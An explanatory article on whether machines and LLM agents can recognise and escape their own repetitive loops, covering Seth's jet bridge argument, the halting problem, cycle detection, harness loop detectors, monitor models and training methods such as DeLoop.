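# Can a machine show that it recognises its own loops? Evidence and tests of self-monitoring

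## What counts as recognising a loop

A machine is in a loop when it keeps returning to the same states, actions or ideas without getting closer to its goal. Ordinary programs do this, and so do language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and AI agents. A language model may produce the same sentence until something stops it, or repeatedly click a button that doesn't work. People usually notice when they are stuck in a loop and try something else. Whether a machine can do the same is a question about self-monitoring, which means that a system tracks its own states or behaviour and uses the result to guide what it does.

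In Freethink's *Why AI gets stuck in infinite loops*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth describes landing at Madrid-Barajas airport, where an AI system operates the jet bridge, the movable corridor between the terminal and the aircraft door. Seth watched the bridge approach the plane, withdraw and approach again until a worker saw the problem and solved it. Drawing partly on Alan Turing's 1936 proof about programs that never stop, Seth concludes that even the smartest AI may remain open to infinite loops forever, "never noticing the problem, never escaping". Noticing a loop and escaping it can happen separately, and a careful account needs to distinguish four things in all.

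- A system is *in a loop* if its behaviour repeats without progress. This is a fact about behaviour, whatever goes on inside.
- A system *carries information* about the loop if something in it differs according to whether it is looping, so that anyone with access could read the fact off.
- A system *recognises* the loop if it represents that its own behaviour is repeating without progress, and this representation affects what it does next.
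- A system *escapes* if it leaves the loop, from whatever cause.

If the jet bridge's controller responds only to the current camera picture, the bridge can loop all morning without storing any trace of its previous attempt. If it also has a log file that records every motor command but that no part of the controller reads, the bridge stores the information without recognising the loop. Recognising a loop also doesn't guarantee escaping it. A walker lost in fog who finds his own footprints understands that he has gone in a circle and picks a new direction, but he may be back at the footprints an hour later. Many people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which Seth lists among the human forms of loopiness, know that the door is locked and still go back to check it.

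Escape without recognition is the most common case. The worker at Madrid broke the loop from outside, and a power cut would also have broken it. Chance can break a loop too. Suppose a cleaning robot lives in a world of two squares. It can sense dirt but not its own location, and it moves left whenever the floor is clean. If it starts in the left square, it will push against the wall forever. If it instead flips a coin to choose between left and right, it will reach the other square in two steps on average, even though it cannot detect that it was stuck.

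Repetition alone does not make a loop. Checking every minute whether a slow job has finished is productive repetition, and an agent that stopped every repeated action would perform worse. At the other extreme, in an exact loop, the system's complete state recurs, so a deterministic system must repeat forever. Most problematic loops in language models do not repeat the complete state exactly.

### Language models and agents

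A large language model takes in text and produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Software appends the token to the text and runs the model again, so a long answer takes thousands of these steps. The model has no memory between runs, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Its parameters, the numbers set in training, don't change, and anything it needs from earlier must be in the text it receives, called the *context*. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation because the software feeds the earlier turns back in with each new question.

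As the model processes the context, it computes large arrays of numbers, called *hidden states* or activations, and derives the next token from them. Users never see these numbers, but researchers can record them and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from them. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. van Duijn and colleagues describe an early result in which adding worked examples of such reasoning to the prompt raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 16% to 47%. The model's written reasoning becomes part of the context, so later steps build on it, including any mistakes it contains.

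An *agent* is a language model plus a *harness*, the ordinary software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, feeds back the results and may stop it after a set number of steps. The harness repeats a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing, which programmers also call a loop. This kind of loop is harmless as long as the rounds make progress.

A model's past can therefore leave traces in two places, the context and the hidden states, and in both there are cases where the information is present but the model does not evidently recognise it. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026), models travelled from one Wikipedia page to another by choosing links. At every step, the prompt listed all the pages the model had already visited, in order. Even the strongest models tested, which included Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, frequently fell into loops once a plan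 had failed.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the hidden states of two reasoning models to tell looping from normal text. Every classifier was right at least 99% of the time, yet the models kept looping. This is limited evidence that the models recognise their loops, because repeated text may well change hidden states in ways that no later computation uses. The researchers' classifiers detected the loops, and the models may have no equivalent mechanism.

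Duan and colleagues also noticed that loops of repeated statements often follow sentences such as "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try ...". A person who wrote this would be reporting an impasse, but from a model it may be a *scripted response*, meaning behaviour that looks like recognition but comes from a fixed rule or a learned turn of phrase, whether or not the system is stuck. The same doubt applies to agents that leave a loop. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gives agents a history in which they have already repeated a failed action several times, and one of its categories is for those that leave the loop with "explicit awareness". The agent's written statement of awareness is some evidence of recognition, but it does not show that the words contributed to the change of course.

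### Three readings of "without added code"

It is not very impressive for a jet bridge to call for help at its fifth failed approach if an engineer has fitted it with a device that counts failures and makes the call. The interesting question is whether a machine can recognise its loops without code added for the purpose. People can mean at least three things by that.

The loosest reading requires that the harness contain no loop detector. This excludes *VLAA-GUI* (2026), an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Its harness includes a "Loop Breaker" that compares recent actions and screens after every action. If the same screen comes up three times without progress, the Loop Breaker instructs the model to change its strategy, so the harness both detects the loop and determines when the model must respond.

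A stricter reading also forbids instructions to watch for loops. *GenXR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build virtual- and augmented-reality software, fails this test because its prompt tells the agent not to repeat an action on the same target once it has had no effect, except when repetition is productive, such as when waiting for a delayed response. The agent still has to work out for itself that its last action did nothing and that the next would be the same, but the prompt tells it that this matters and what to do about it. Escaping a loop under such a prompt is therefore better evidence of recognition than escaping with a loop detector, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have checked for loops unprompted.

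Under the strictest of the three, a model must not have been trained on examples of getting unstuck. The reason comes from research on whether models can report their own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that extra training on a task may install a mechanism for that task alone, so success would show what training can induce but would be little evidence of a general capacity. Hardly any model in use could meet this requirement, because human writing is full of people who realise they are getting nowhere and start afresh, and training that rewards finished tasks also rewards leaving loops along the way. In practice, one can only ask whether developers deliberately trained the model to escape loops, and how different the test is from anything in its training.

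These readings also determine what counts as "the machine". Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that self-monitoring may arise in a whole system, including its harness, rather than within the model. On that view, the agent in *VLAA-GUI* does monitor itself. It would be odd to deny this, but the credit belongs to a detector that somebody wrote.

A fourth reading requires the machine to escape without following any rule. This is too strict to help distinguish one machine from another, because nothing could meet it. Everything a computer does follows from its program and its inputs, and a trained network is in this respect a very large rule that nobody wrote by hand. Adding random choices would not help, because escaping by luck is no more recognition than escaping by a programmed rule. Brains arguably fail the test as well, since evolution and learning have given animals boredom, fatigue and frustration,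 which all tend to break off fruitless activity. Seth would dispute the comparison, since he argues in the Freethink essay that living creatures almost always find a way out because they exist in physical time and must keep themselves alive. But evolution also built in the drive to stay alive, and that drive works imperfectly, as Seth's own human examples show (the digger wasp is the standard example among insects).

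### Processes about the task and processes about oneself

Seth also imagines a smarter jet bridge, with a model of its own behaviour that allows it to detect when it is failing. Steering towards the aircraft door is a *first-order* process because it is about the task, while tracking how the steering is going is *second-order* because it is about the system's own first-order processes. Psychologists similarly describe human metacognition as monitoring joined to control. Recognition as defined above needs both, and van Duijn and colleagues find the evidence for control in language models even weaker than the evidence for monitoring.

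Every layer of a language model computes on the hidden states of the layer before, so taking the model's own states as input isn't enough to make a state second-order. For Singh and colleagues, the *content* of a second-order state must concern another state or process. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal quantity passes a threshold. Such a rule could be reliable and still lack this content. Similarly, a circuit could make "Wait, let me try another approach" more probable whenever recent text resembles earlier text. It would often get the model out of a loop, but it would activate just as readily while the model was copying out a refrain.

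Singh and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They offer no decisive test, but they name properties that would strengthen the case for representation, and these apply fairly directly to loops. A state that means "I am repeating myself without progress" should respond to loops across different wordings and tasks. Later processing should use it as information about how the work is going, for instance to choose a new plan or lower confidence. And although its usual cue is repetition, the state should be inactive when repetition is productive and active when each round looks new on the surface but makes no progress.

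A different requirement is *privileged access*, which means that a system has information about itself that an outside observer could not get from the same inputs and outputs. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses that example and gives a strict definition for language models. A model has privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only its input and output texts cannot.

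Sampling temperature, the setting that governs how randomly a model chooses each token, illustrates how a self-report can fall short. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025) describes a model that correctly identified its own temperature from a sentence it had just produced. Song and colleagues tested this in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) by giving other models the same prompt and sentence. According to Aoki and colleagues, the other models could also infer the temperature, and self-reflection did not improve accuracy. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, because it was judging the style of the text, as any reader might.

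### Inspection or inference

This dispute reflects an old disagreement about how people know their own minds. According to the *inspection* view, we look inward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) traces this view to John Locke, who wrote of an "internal Sense" directed at the operations of the mind, and to Immanuel Kant. According to the *inference* view, we learn about ourselves much as we learn about other people, by interpreting behaviour. For example, you may conclude that you like Thai food after noticing that you keep driving across town for it. Supporters of this view cite experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one, the position of stockings on display influenced which pair shoppers picked, but the shoppers were unaware of this and denied it when the experimenters suggested it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes,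 however, that the leading defenders of the inference view all leave room for some more direct awareness, of sensations for example.

Researchers who study language models are divided in a similar way. Comsa and Shanahan require only that a self-report be accurate and be caused in part by the internal state it describes, and they allow a speaker to apply to itself the same "theory of mind" it applies to others. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), prefers a stricter definition from Song and colleagues, which requires the process behind the report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that learns about itself by reading its own transcript would not qualify if another model could read the transcript equally well.

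The choice between these views matters a great deal for loops, because the evidence of a loop is usually in the transcript. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a method for analysing failed agent runs, defines a "step loop" by comparing two consecutive stretches of recorded steps and judging whether the later one repeats the earlier with no observable progress. A language model can make this judgement. *VisGym* (2026) likewise uses a model to label looping in the traces of other models' runs. If outside observers can detect loops this way, an agent is seldom the only one who can know that it is in a loop, and its accurate report of one is not evidence that it looked inward.

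A loop is also a series of steps over time, so no single click or sentence is a loop. Philosophers generally limit introspection to what is going on in the mind now or a moment ago, so even a person needs memory to know that this is the fourth attempt. A language model relies largely on its context for that memory. If the harness trims old steps to save space, the evidence of earlier attempts may be lost, and the model's failure to recognise the loop then reflects the missing record more than a lack of ability.

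It seems reasonable to count inference as recognition. An agent recognises its loop when it rereads its steps, takes them to be its own, concludes that they are leading nowhere and changes course for that reason, even though an observer could have reached the same conclusion. Evidence that a model can inspect its own internal states would be more surprising, and loops offer one limited way to look for it. Duan and colleagues found that hidden states begin to cycle before the text repeats word for word. A model that broke off at that stage might be responding to something inside itself, but only if a careful reader could not yet tell from the text that it was looping.

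## What computability theory rules out and what it leaves open

Seth's claim that even the smartest AI may remain vulnerable to infinite loops rests partly on a theorem about computer programs in general. The theorem is correct, but it concerns a much harder task than noticing that a jet bridge has missed the door five times.

### The halting problem

The *halting problem* is to work out, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can solve it in every case. Turing's 1936 paper dealt with closely related questions, such as whether a machine will ever print a particular symbol, and the name "halting problem" seems to come from the logician Martin Davis in the 1950s.

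Suppose that somebody has written a program H that does solve it. H takes the text of any program and any input, and after a finite time it prints either "stops" or "runs forever", always correctly. It is then easy to write another program, D, which contains H and works as follows:

1. D takes in the text of a program P.
2. D uses H to find out whether P would stop if P received its own text as input.
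3. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.

D can be given its own text as input. If H prints "stops" for this case, D runs forever, and if H prints "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so H cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that decides correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program stops. Each candidate for H fails on some program, but no single program defeats them all, because for any one program and input, either a procedure that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "runs forever" is correct, though we may not know which. The proof also requires H to answer either "stops" or "runs forever". If a detector may also print "unknown", D cannot force it to give a wrong answer, and all its definite answers can be correct.

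Detectors of this more modest kind can be very effective. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes several, each specialised in one type of endless behaviour. The detectors work on Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a small table of rules. The researchers belong to an online collaboration that wanted to know how long a machine with two symbols and five states, or rows in its table, can run on a blank tape before it stops. They had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines would ever stop.

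*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that 133,005,895 of these machines never stop. One loop detector settled 95.5% of those, and other general methods settled all but 13 of the rest, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters its loop only after more than 5 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps, so nobody could have discovered the loop by watching the machine run.

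Among five-state Turing machines that start on a blank tape, the longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps, so any such machine still running after that will never stop. No general method finds such a limit for larger machines. A 25-state machine can search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and stop only if it finds one. Anyone who could tell whether this machine stops would know whether the conjecture is true. People have no known method that works for every program either, so the theorem alone does not put machines at a disadvantage.

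### Seth's argument

In his Freethink essay, Seth combines Turing's result with an argument about monitors. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that follows an algorithm can fall into a loop without detecting it.
2. A monitor with a model of the system's behaviour will catch some of these failures, but the monitor can fail too.
3. A monitor of the monitor can also fail, and so can any further monitor. Each level makes the system more robust, but no finite stack makes it completely safe.
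4. Living creatures almost always find a way out, although they don't have many levels of self-monitoring. Most people can manage about three, as in "knowing that we know that we know".
5. Living creatures must therefore escape by some other means.

Seth suggests that the other means involves time. In an algorithm, only the order of the steps matters, so a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps without changing the computation. But a living body must continually use energy to hold off decay. Seth thinks that conscious experience helps with this by bringing together information that matters for survival, and that the constant pressure to stay alive filters out what is irrelevant. He offers this as a hypothesis and concedes that stacked monitors might be enough for a satisfactory jet bridge.

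The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has a name for the ability in question: *jootsing*, from "jumping out of the system". One of his puzzles, from the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, illustrates it well. You start with the string MI and may apply four rules in any order:

- add a U to a string that ends in I
- double everything after the M
- replace III with U
- delete UU

The task is to reach MU. A program that only applies the rules will produce new strings forever. A person will usually stop after a while and think about the rules. The number of I's starts at one, and the rules can change it only by doubling it or subtracting three, so it can never become a multiple of three. MU contains no I's, and zero is a multiple of three, so MU cannot be reached.

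The person has jumped out of the letter game into arithmetic, but arithmetic has its own rules, and a program could do the same counting. Hofstadter accepts that a program which jumps out of one system still follows rules at another level. Rickles, in *The 'No-Jootsing Theorem' and the Nature of Consciousness*, treats this as a limitation of AI, since a program that changes its own rules does so under deeper rules. But in a passage that Rickles quotes, Hofstadter writes that nobody can formalise the whole endless process of jumping out of systems "either in a computer or in any finite brain". If he is right, the limit applies to people too. Hofstadter also looked forward to computers that could jump out of systems, and he supervised Marshall's work on a program, described in *Metacat* (1999), that was designed to recognise when its own processing had become repetitive and to break out.

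### The regress of monitors

Seth is right that some loop could get past any finite stack of monitors, but how much this matters depends on how often it happens. If each monitor missed one loop in ten, and their misses were independent, three monitors together would miss only one loop in a thousand. Real monitors tend to miss some of the same loops, so the true rate would be higher, but it could still be low. Turing's theorem guarantees that any detector will fail on some program, but it doesn't determine how often a particular jet bridge will run into trouble.

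The theorem also concerns predicting an unlimited future, whereas a stuck system mostly needs to check its recent past. After five failed approaches, the jet bridge has good reason to call for help, even if the sixth would have worked. An occasional false alarm is acceptable here, though the definition of H doesn't allow any.

People also act on probabilities when they have no proof. A six-state machine called Antihydra, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly applies a rule. If the number x is even, the next number is 3x/2, and if x is odd, the next number is (3x − 1)/2. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. The machine stops only if, at some point, it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. When Blanchard and colleagues wrote, nobody had proved that it never stops, but a rough calculation put the probability of it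 stopping below 10<sup>−224,000,000</sup>, so it would be sensible not to wait for it.

Not every monitor needs a monitor of its own. A timer that counts down from a thousand cannot get into a loop, because every tick brings it closer to zero, where it stops. If it then shuts down the program it monitors, it will end any loop without recognising it. The timer's hardware could fail, as a brain can, but its main drawback is that it cannot distinguish a stuck program from a slow one. A limit of 47 million steps would cut off the longest-running five-state machine just before it stopped on its own.

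Clocks also weaken the contrast Seth draws between bodies and algorithms. An algorithm on paper has no access to physical time, but a computer can read a clock and act on it, and a robot can return to its charger when its battery runs low. These abilities fall far short of the rich experience of time that Seth describes, but they are enough to end a loop.

A machine can have a complete model of itself without a similar regress, in which the model would have to include a model of the model, and so on without end. The computer scientist John Case explains why on his web page *Machine Self-Reference*, using the example of a robot with a transparent front. The robot stands before a mirror, reads its own program in the reflection and copies it onto a board. The copy is outside the robot, so it can be complete without containing a further copy. Programs can do the same without mirrors, by a method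 that resembles the way single-celled organisms reproduce. Case traces the idea to the logician Stephen Kleene. However, a machine with a complete description of itself may still be unable to predict what it will do. In the halting proof, D receives its own full text, and H still cannot give the right answer about D.

### Finite memory and Floyd's method

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> different states. If it is deterministic and receives no input, then within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps it must either stop or run out of new states and return to an earlier one. If it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. So in principle, one can detect every exact loop by running the machine for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. In practice this would take too long for all but the smallest machines,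 since even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Many loops are much shorter than this. One way to find them is to run two copies of the process, one at twice the speed of the other, and check after each step whether they are in the same state. Donald Knuth credited this method to Robert Floyd, though it does not appear in Floyd's published work.

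One example is a process that squares a number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 11. Starting from 0, it produces 0, 1, 2, 5, 4, 6, 4, 6, 4 and so on. (4 follows 5 because 5² + 1 is 26, which leaves a remainder of 4.) The slow pointer moves one place along this sequence at each step, and the fast pointer moves two.

| Step | Slow pointer | Fast pointer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0 | 0 |
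| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The pointers first meet at step 4, which proves that the process is in a loop. Once both are inside the loop, the distance between them grows by one place per step, so it must eventually become a multiple of the loop's length, and they are then in the same state. To find where the loop begins, we move the slow pointer back to 0 and advance both pointers one place at a time. The slow one goes through 0, 1, 2, 5, 4 while the other goes through 4, 6, 4, 6, 4. They meet after four moves, so the loop begins at the fifth number in the sequence.

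Floyd's method stores only two states, however long the process runs. That is still more memory than the process itself uses, so a machine that needs all its memory for its task cannot also check itself this way. This partly supports Seth's regress, because the detector has to be added to the process. But the detector does not need a second detector to monitor it, because a process with finite memory either stops or eventually makes the two stored states match, and the check ends in both cases.

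Floyd's method has two limitations that matter more for practical machines. It assumes that the machine receives no outside input, but a jet bridge has a camera, and a change in the light may break a pattern that would otherwise have continued. The method also tests only whether two states are equal, so it cannot distinguish a useless cycle from a useful one, such as that of a traffic light controller, which should repeat the same states all day.

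### Loops without repeated states

For language models, checking for an exactly repeated state rarely helps, because the context keeps growing. When a model has written the same sentence five times, its context contains five copies, and the next repetition makes six. The complete state is therefore new each time, and the extra copy may affect what the model writes next. A loop could be exact in a setup that agents seldom use, where the harness keeps only the latest thousand tokens and always chooses the most probable next one. The same thousand tokens would then always have the same continuation.

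Some Turing machines similarly repeat one pattern while moving steadily along the tape. Blanchard and colleagues call them *translated cyclers*. Because the pattern keeps appearing in a new place, no complete state ever recurs. Their loop detector can still prove that these machines never stop, without comparing whole tapes. At each step, it records the machine's row in the rule table and the symbol it reads, and looks for a sequence that occurs twice in succession. It then checks the position of the head, the part that reads and writes. If the head was in the same place at the start of both occurrences, the loop is exact. If it was at the furthest point it had yet reached, on the same side both times, the pattern will continue along the tape forever.

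The check on the head's position is necessary because a machine that has repeated a sequence might later return to an old symbol that changes what it does next. No corresponding check exists for a language model, because each new token can depend on anything in the context, including text from before the repetition began. Twenty identical sentences in a row are strong evidence that a model is stuck, but they don't prove that it would never have stopped.

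In many loops the text doesn't repeat. An agent may click "Save", reload the page and click "Save" again, giving a differently worded reason each time while the clock on the screen moves on. The agent is repeating the same attempt without making progress, but no two of its states are equal. The string puzzle is a more extreme case, as a program searching for MU can produce a new string at every step and still get no closer to it.

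Judging progress requires a goal and some measure of the distance to it. Programmers sometimes have an exact measure. To prove that a piece of code will finish, they look for a whole number that falls on every round and cannot go below zero, as in the countdown timer. An agent repairing a program can count the tests that still fail, although this number may rise before it falls. Often the distance is hidden, and a player racing through Wikipedia can only estimate from the page names how many links remain on the shortest route. Making progress can also mean moving away from the goal for a while, as on the way out of some mazes. An agent required to show improvement at every step would give up in such a maze, but it could walk in circles forever if it never had to improve.

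Seth's argument has more force here than it does against loop detectors in general. He connects infinite loops with the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is how a machine can act on what is relevant without first considering everything that is not. A hungry animal has at least a rough answer, because it needs no one to give it a goal and can feel from its hunger how badly the search for food is going. An artificial agent's goals and sense of progress come from its designers, training and users, and may fail in a situation that nobody foresaw.

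It is less clear that only a living creature could have such a sense of progress. Besides obsessive-compulsive disorder, the human exceptions Seth grants include the repetitive behaviour that can follow frontal lobe damage, repetitive actions in severe autism and Tourette's syndrome, and addiction. He thinks these support his argument because they reflect disturbances in normal brain function. They do suggest that escaping a loop depends on particular brain mechanisms. But a person with frontal damage is alive, conscious and as subject to time as anyone else, so these properties cannot be sufficient for escaping loops. Seth's argument requires them to be necessary, and they might be, but the human cases don't show that.

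This argument about loops seems to have drawn no published reply of its own. Discussion has centred on Seth's broader view that consciousness depends on life. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness, and *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* planned to publish Seth's paper with replies. One critical blog post, *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, praises the paper's use of empirical research. Its writer had considered the view important but poorly motivated before reading the paper. Someone could accept everything Seth claims about consciousness and still think that an unconscious machine can get itself out of loops.

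## Escapes that were programmed, prompted or trained in

Many machines already get out of loops because engineers wrote loop detectors for them, users told them to watch for repetition, or training rewarded them for changing course. Evidence that a machine recognises its own loops must therefore show more than an escape that one of these methods could explain.

### Programs that check for loops

Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, once had an hour of unsaved work in Microsoft Word when the program went into an infinite loop. He paused Word with a debugging tool, moved execution to just after the loop and let the program continue. Word worked normally again, and he saved the document. Carbin, Misailovic and colleagues quote his email in *Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops with Jolt* and describe a system that automates what he did.

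Jolt, a tool published in 2011, records what a program changed during one pass through a loop and compares this with the next pass. If the two records are identical, the loop is making no progress, and Jolt lets the user make the program jump to the code after the loop. In tests on eight known infinite loops in five common utilities, Jolt detected seven, each in less than a second. Escaping the loop always gave more useful output than shutting the program down, and for *ping* and *look* the output matched that of a corrected version.

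Deciding what counts as a change was harder. While the search tool *grep* was stuck, it kept printing invisible colour codes, which altered counters in a system library, so the researchers had to tell Jolt to ignore those counters. The loop Jolt missed was in *indent*, which tidies program code. Each pass added an invisible character to the output, so the state was always new. Jolt also compares only consecutive passes, so it would miss a program that alternates between two states, which Floyd's method would catch. Jolt may also report a loop when one part of a program is correctly waiting for another.

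Michael Anderson, Donald Perlis and colleagues at the University of Maryland developed a more general design, the *metacognitive loop*. Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, in *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, describe its three steps:

1. *Monitor* events and note any anomaly, meaning a departure from what the system expected.
2. *Assess* what type of anomaly it is and which strategies might deal with it.
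3. *Guide* a strategy into place, and keep monitoring in case the repair causes new anomalies.

A jet bridge built this way might be given the expectation that each approach will end at the aircraft door. A fifth miss would violate that expectation even if every approach were different, so the method is not limited to exact repeats. Amir and colleagues also mention a study of programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. These programs usually recover slowly when the rewards suddenly change, but adding even a minimal metacognitive loop significantly improved their performance.

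This is closer to recognition than Jolt is, because the system represents its own failure and chooses a response. But somebody still has to decide which expectations the system checks. Amir and colleagues distinguish self-monitoring, which they think operating systems and insects can have, from explicit self-awareness, in which a system has a model of itself that its general reasoning can use.

### Loop detectors in agent harnesses

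Today's AI agents mostly rely on simpler checks. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the source code of eleven harnesses, most of them for agents that write software. Their approaches to repetition differ widely:

| Agent | What triggers the detector | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Any of five patterns, such as a repeated action with the same result, or alternating actions | The harness treats the agent as stuck |
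| Gemini CLI | Five identical tool calls or ten identical pieces of text; after 30 turns, a language model also checks | The harness stops the loop |
| Hermes | Two identical failed calls | The model receives a warning; a full stop after eight is optional |
| OpenCode | Three identical calls in a row | The user decides |
| Claude Code, Codex, Pi | No detector | The agent continues |

Training may explain why Claude Code or Codex sometimes leaves a loop unaided, but a detector in the harness does not, at least in the versions that Barbaste and colleagues examined in July 2026.

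Many of these detectors use a *hash*, which turns a piece of text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and any change to the text almost certainly gives a different one. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one such detector in an agent called OpenDev. OpenDev's harness fingerprints each tool call's name and arguments and keeps the latest 20 fingerprints. If one fingerprint occurs three times, the harness warns the model and skips the call. If the model then repeats the call, the harness pauses and asks the user what to do.

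Suppose that two agents are trying to find out why a printer shows error 49. The letters stand for fingerprints.

| Call | An agent that repeats itself exactly | | An agent that rewords its search | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search "printer error 49" | A | Search "printer error 49" | A |
| 2 | Open the top result | B | Search "error 49 printer" | C |
| 3 | Search "printer error 49" | A | Search "what is printer error 49" | D |
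| 4 | Open the top result | B | Search "error 49 on a printer" | E |
| 5 | Search "printer error 49" | A | Search "printer shows error 49" | F |

At call 5, fingerprint A occurs for the third time, so the harness steps in. The agent that rewords its search has produced five different fingerprints and can carry on until it reaches some other limit, even if every search returns the same pages. The detector will also wrongly flag a programming agent that runs the same tests after each of three repairs, even though each run gives new information.

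One solution is to compare results as well as calls. The harness in *MANTA* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, checks whether consecutive searches return the same set of results. If they do, it steers the agent towards reading what it has found or giving an answer. This would catch the reworded printer searches, but it would miss an agent that finds a slightly different set of useless pages each time.

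The crudest protection is a limit on the number of steps, but even this can fail. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects for loops that could run without an effective limit, and confirmed 68 cases in 47 projects. Popular toolkits include such limits, but developers leave them out or put them in the wrong place. In one project, an instruction to stop ended only an inner loop, while the outer loop kept running as long as the model produced requests for more web searches.

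A detector may also stop the loop without changing the model. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeat a tool call and get back exactly the same result. They gave one agent, based on the small language model Qwen3-8B, a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead. In 71.3% of tasks, the model still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Someone who saw only the calls that ran would have overestimated how well the model avoided repetition.

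### Separate monitors

A harness can also use a second language model as its detector. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, tested this with Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google. After every two steps, they asked a second copy of the model to label the agent's recent work as looping, drifting, stuck or on track. If necessary, the monitor also wrote short guidance, which the harness added to the agent's context. On tasks prone to loops, the monitor reduced repetition by 52–62% and increased computation by about 11%.

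Khan and Khan also trained a probe to detect trouble from the agent's hidden states, with no measurable overhead. The best version would rank a troubled step above a healthy one about 84% of the time. However, they had only 35 training examples, with approximate labels, and describe the work as a feasibility study. Both monitors helped mainly on open-ended tasks and those prone to loops, and made no difference or did harm on more structured ones.

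The monitor that wrote guidance was the same model as the agent, so a model may be able to identify a loop when asked but fail to check for one while working. The results don't establish this, because Khan and Khan compared runs with and without a monitor but did not test guidance added at random moments. Any interruption might have reduced the repetition. In two smaller models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the monitor intervened but the quality of the work did not improve.

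### Instructions and reminders

Prompts can stop some loops without a detector. OpenDev uses a helper agent to explore program code, and early versions of this agent read the same files repeatedly. The developers added stopping conditions to its prompt, including a rule to stop immediately if it reread a file. They report that this solved the problem, but give no figures.

Such instructions tend to lose their effect in long sessions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports that models consistently drifted away from the instructions at the start of their context in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. The developers therefore made the harness insert short reminders just before the points where the agent tended to go wrong. At first, some reminders appeared on every round and the agent began to loop on them, so the developers limited how often each could appear.

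The measured benefit of a prompt varies a great deal. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent that automates the analysis of DNA sequencing data. When the model repeats a tool call, the harness prompts it to write a summary instead. This happened 14 times in the recorded sessions and ended the loop 12 times. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues prompted a stuck agent to reflect on what had gone wrong, it looped in 55.3% of tasks, barely fewer than the 57.3% without the prompt. The prompt in *RADAgent* may work better because it gives the model a specific action, but the two systems differ in too many ways to be sure. In both, the harness detected the problem and the model only had to respond.

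### Training on loops

Chen and colleagues had much more success with training. Their method, DeLoop, takes its examples from the agent's own runs:

1. Find a step where the agent repeated a call and got the same result.
2. Find the next step in that run where it did something different that was not a repeat.
3. Train the model to prefer the later action to the repeated one, given the history that preceded the repeat.

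The training raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the repeated one. It doesn't need information about whether the agent eventually succeeded. The researchers used 8,000 such pairs from CodeGym, a collection of tasks that agents solve through many tool calls. The share of tasks in which Qwen3-8B looped fell from 57.3% to 6.1% after training.

The agent may have repeated itself less only because it stopped sooner and had fewer chances to do so. Its average number of steps per task fell from 15.0 to 4.7, while its success rate hardly changed, at about 25%. But giving up early would not explain why a larger model, Qwen3-32B, succeeded more often after the same kind of training, with its success rate rising from 37.7% to 44.8%. At least in that case, the training seems to have helped the agent use its steps better.

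### Does "wait" change anything?

Developers rarely train models on loops this directly. More often, they use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to mathematics or programming problems, and the model learns to write phrases like "Wait" and "Let me try another way". *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, for keywords that signal reflection, and about 97.2% of the matches were *wait*. A word this common could be a useful part of the reasoning or mostly a habit.

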